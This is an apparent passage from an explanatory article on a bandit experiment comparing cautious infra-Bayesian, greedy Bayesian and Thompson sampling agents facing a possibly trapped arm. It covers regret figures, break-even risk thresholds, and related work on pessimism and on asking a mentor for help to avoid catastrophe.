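| 99% | Thompson | 99% | 8% | 38.4 | 115 |
| 99% | Greedy | 1% | 64.5% | 624 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson | 1% | 64.5% | 581 | 950 |
| 1% | Cautious | None | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
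| 1% | Greedy | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 5.6 |
| 1% | Thompson | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 7.6 |

Regret on each pull is the difference in average reward between the best arm in that world and the arm the agent pulled, whether or not the loss of 1,000 occurs. These figures imply that each run had 100 pulls and that the trapped arm caused a catastrophe on 1% of its pulls. In a safe world, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to the regret, so a regret of 40 means 100 pulls. In a risky world, 100 pulls of the trapped arm add 960, or 9.6 each. The trapped arm earns 0.4 more than the other in ordinary rewards, so catastrophes must lower its average reward by 10 per pull, which is 1% of 1,000.

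The catastrophe rates are all multiples of half a percentage point, as they would be with 200 runs. With that many runs, chance could easily explain the difference between 4.5% and 8%, but not the difference between 4.5% and 64.5%.

### How the agents reach these results

The cautious agent behaves in much the same way in safe and risky worlds. It starts with a random arm. If the arm pays, it is more likely to be the better-paying arm, which might be trapped, so the agent switches to the other one. If the arm doesn't pay, the agent stays with it. The agent usually settles on the arm that pays less, and in the median run it pulls the better-paying arm only once. This is the right policy in a risky world, but in a safe world the agent earns about 30 over the run when it could have earned 70.

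The greedy Bayesian with a 1% prior finds the higher-reward arm and keeps pulling it until it loses 1,000. Such a loss is impossible in a safe world, so it shows that the arm is trapped, and the agent switches. The chance of at least one catastrophe in 100 pulls is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, close to the observed rate. The median regret of 624 corresponds to 65 pulls of the trapped arm. The agent can learn that the arm is trapped because its prior gives risky worlds a positive weight, but the only decisive evidence is a catastrophe. Until then, each uneventful pull slightly raises the probability it assigns to a safe world.

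When 99% of worlds are safe, the median understates the Bayesian's regret because it leaves out the few risky worlds. In a risky world, this Bayesian pulls the trapped arm about 63 times on average, for an expected regret of about 609. But only 1% of worlds are risky, so this adds about 6 to its average regret. The cautious agent still does much worse on average because its regret is nearly 40 in almost every run.

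### A break-even risk of 4%

Suppose a Bayesian knows which arm pays more, and let r be the probability that the world is risky. The expected rewards for the next pull are

better-paying arm: 0.7 − 10r

other arm: 0.3.

They are equal when r is 0.04. The same threshold applies if the Bayesian isn't yet sure which arm pays more. When r is above 0.04, a greedy Bayesian prefers the arm that probably pays less, as the cautious agent does.

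A prior of 5% would therefore have protected the greedy Bayesian in most runs, even though the true figure was 99%. About 24 uneventful pulls of the trapped arm would lower its belief from 5% to below 4%, but the agent would usually have settled on the other arm long before then. With a prior of 10%, it would take about 98 such pulls, almost the whole run.

A Bayesian who plans all 100 pulls in advance has a slightly higher threshold, because the plan can include switching arms after a catastrophe. Pulling the higher-reward arm until a catastrophe occurs gains 40 over the run in a safe world and loses about 609 in a risky one. The expected gain and loss are equal when 40(1 − r) = 609r, which makes r about 6.2%, so this planner would still pull that arm at r = 5%.

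Thompson sampling has no such threshold. With a 5% prior, it would initially treat the world as safe on about 95% of pulls, even if the possible loss were a million. A prior just above the threshold therefore protects an agent that maximises expected reward, but not one that uses Thompson sampling.

The break-even risk depends on the size of the loss. With a loss of 10,000 instead of 1,000, the greedy Bayesian's threshold would fall to 0.4%, and the difference between a prior of 0.1% and one of 1% would decide the outcome. *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (2021) gives a general bound for Thompson sampling with the wrong prior. Over H rounds, the error changes the expected reward by at most

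2H² × D × B,

where D is the greatest difference between the probabilities that the two priors give to any event, and B is the largest possible gap between the arms' average rewards. For the trap test, with priors of 1% and 99%, the bound is about 188,000, although no agent's regret can exceed 960. It is far too loose to be useful here, but it does grow in proportion to B, which a rare, very large loss can make large.

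### Between a single prior and complete ignorance

The cautious agent allowed every probability of risk from 0 to 1, while each Bayesian agent used a single probability. An agent that plans for the worst probability in its range avoids the higher-reward arm only if that range extends above 4%. With evidence that at most 3% of worlds were risky, the cautious agent could have pulled that arm and saved nearly 40 in a typical safe run.

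Neither method needs a precise probability. The Bayesian needs to judge whether the risk, averaged over its uncertainty, is above or below the threshold, and the cautious agent needs to know whether the evidence rules out a risk above it. They can disagree when the evidence allows any risk from 0.1% to 10%. The cautious agent then avoids the higher-reward arm, while the Bayesian's choice depends on how it weights the range.

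Minimising the greatest regret, which corrected the excessive caution in Savage's ladder problem, makes little difference here. Suppose the agent knows which arm has the higher reward but nothing about the risk. Avoiding that arm for a whole run when it is safe has a regret of 40, and pulling it until a catastrophe when it hides a trap has an expected regret of about 609. The greatest regret is smallest if the agent commits to that arm with a probability of only 6.2% and otherwise avoids it, which reduces the greatest regret from 40 to 37.5. So someone who has no idea how common traps are has a good reason for caution, because wrongly pulling the arm loses far more than wrongly avoiding it.

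An agent can also use a prior to choose the set. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that ranks its models of the world by their current probability and takes the most probable ones until they cover a chosen share, such as 95%. It then maximises its worst-case expected reward over those models. In the trap test, an agent with this setting would ignore the risky worlds if their total probability were 1%, and would guard against them if it were somewhat more than 5%. Unlike the Bayesian's 4% cut-off, this one doesn't depend on the size of the loss, so the designer has to choose a share that suits the stakes.

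Cohen and Hutter cite 2003 experiments by Gaskett in which a more extreme form of pessimism did more harm than good. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) likewise calls worst-case analysis overly pessimistic, because it assumes the environment is hostile to the agent. It mentions less conservative methods that average over part of the set, but these require a way to weight the possibilities, which the researchers designed their cautious agent to do without.

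### Finding out about a trap without setting it off

The baker could start with the mill that promised the better flour because bad flour did little harm and was easy to notice. Testing for a trap is slow and can lead to large losses. It takes about 69 uneventful pulls to halve the odds that the world is risky, and if it is risky, each pull has an expected regret of 9.6. The cautious agent avoids this test, so in a safe world it never learns that the better-paying arm is harmless.

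An agent can lose less reward by asking for help. Cohen and Hutter's agent can let a mentor choose its action, and does so more often when the mentor seems likely to do much better. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least about as well as the mentor's, while the chance of asking approaches zero. The proof assumes realizability, which infra-Bayesianism was meant to avoid.

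Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study mistakes that can't be undone. The payoff in each round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The learner can ask a mentor for help and tries to maximise the product of these chances. In general, any algorithm either keeps asking the mentor or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in the standard sense, their algorithm's regret and its rate of asking both approach zero.

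The trap in the 2026 experiment is milder because an agent that loses 1,000 can continue and use what it has learned. If the first catastrophe ended the run, a Bayesian with a 1% prior could not act on what it had learned.

### What the designers supplied

The trap experiment also doesn't test the main claim for infra-Bayesianism, that it can cope when no complete hypothesis is true. Every agent started with the possible payment chances, the two kinds of world and the rule that only the better-paying arm could be trapped, so the true world was always among its hypotheses. If the risky worlds had been left out, the cautious agent would also have pulled the better-paying arm, because its worst case would not have included a trap.

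A person can write such a list by hand for two arms and two kinds of world. The researchers' program handles only a finite number of outcomes and a small number of hypotheses, and they leave larger problems to future work, including those in which actions have later consequences. More experience wouldn't help the cautious agent in the trap test. In a safe world, it would keep losing 0.4 per pull, or about 400 over a thousand pulls.
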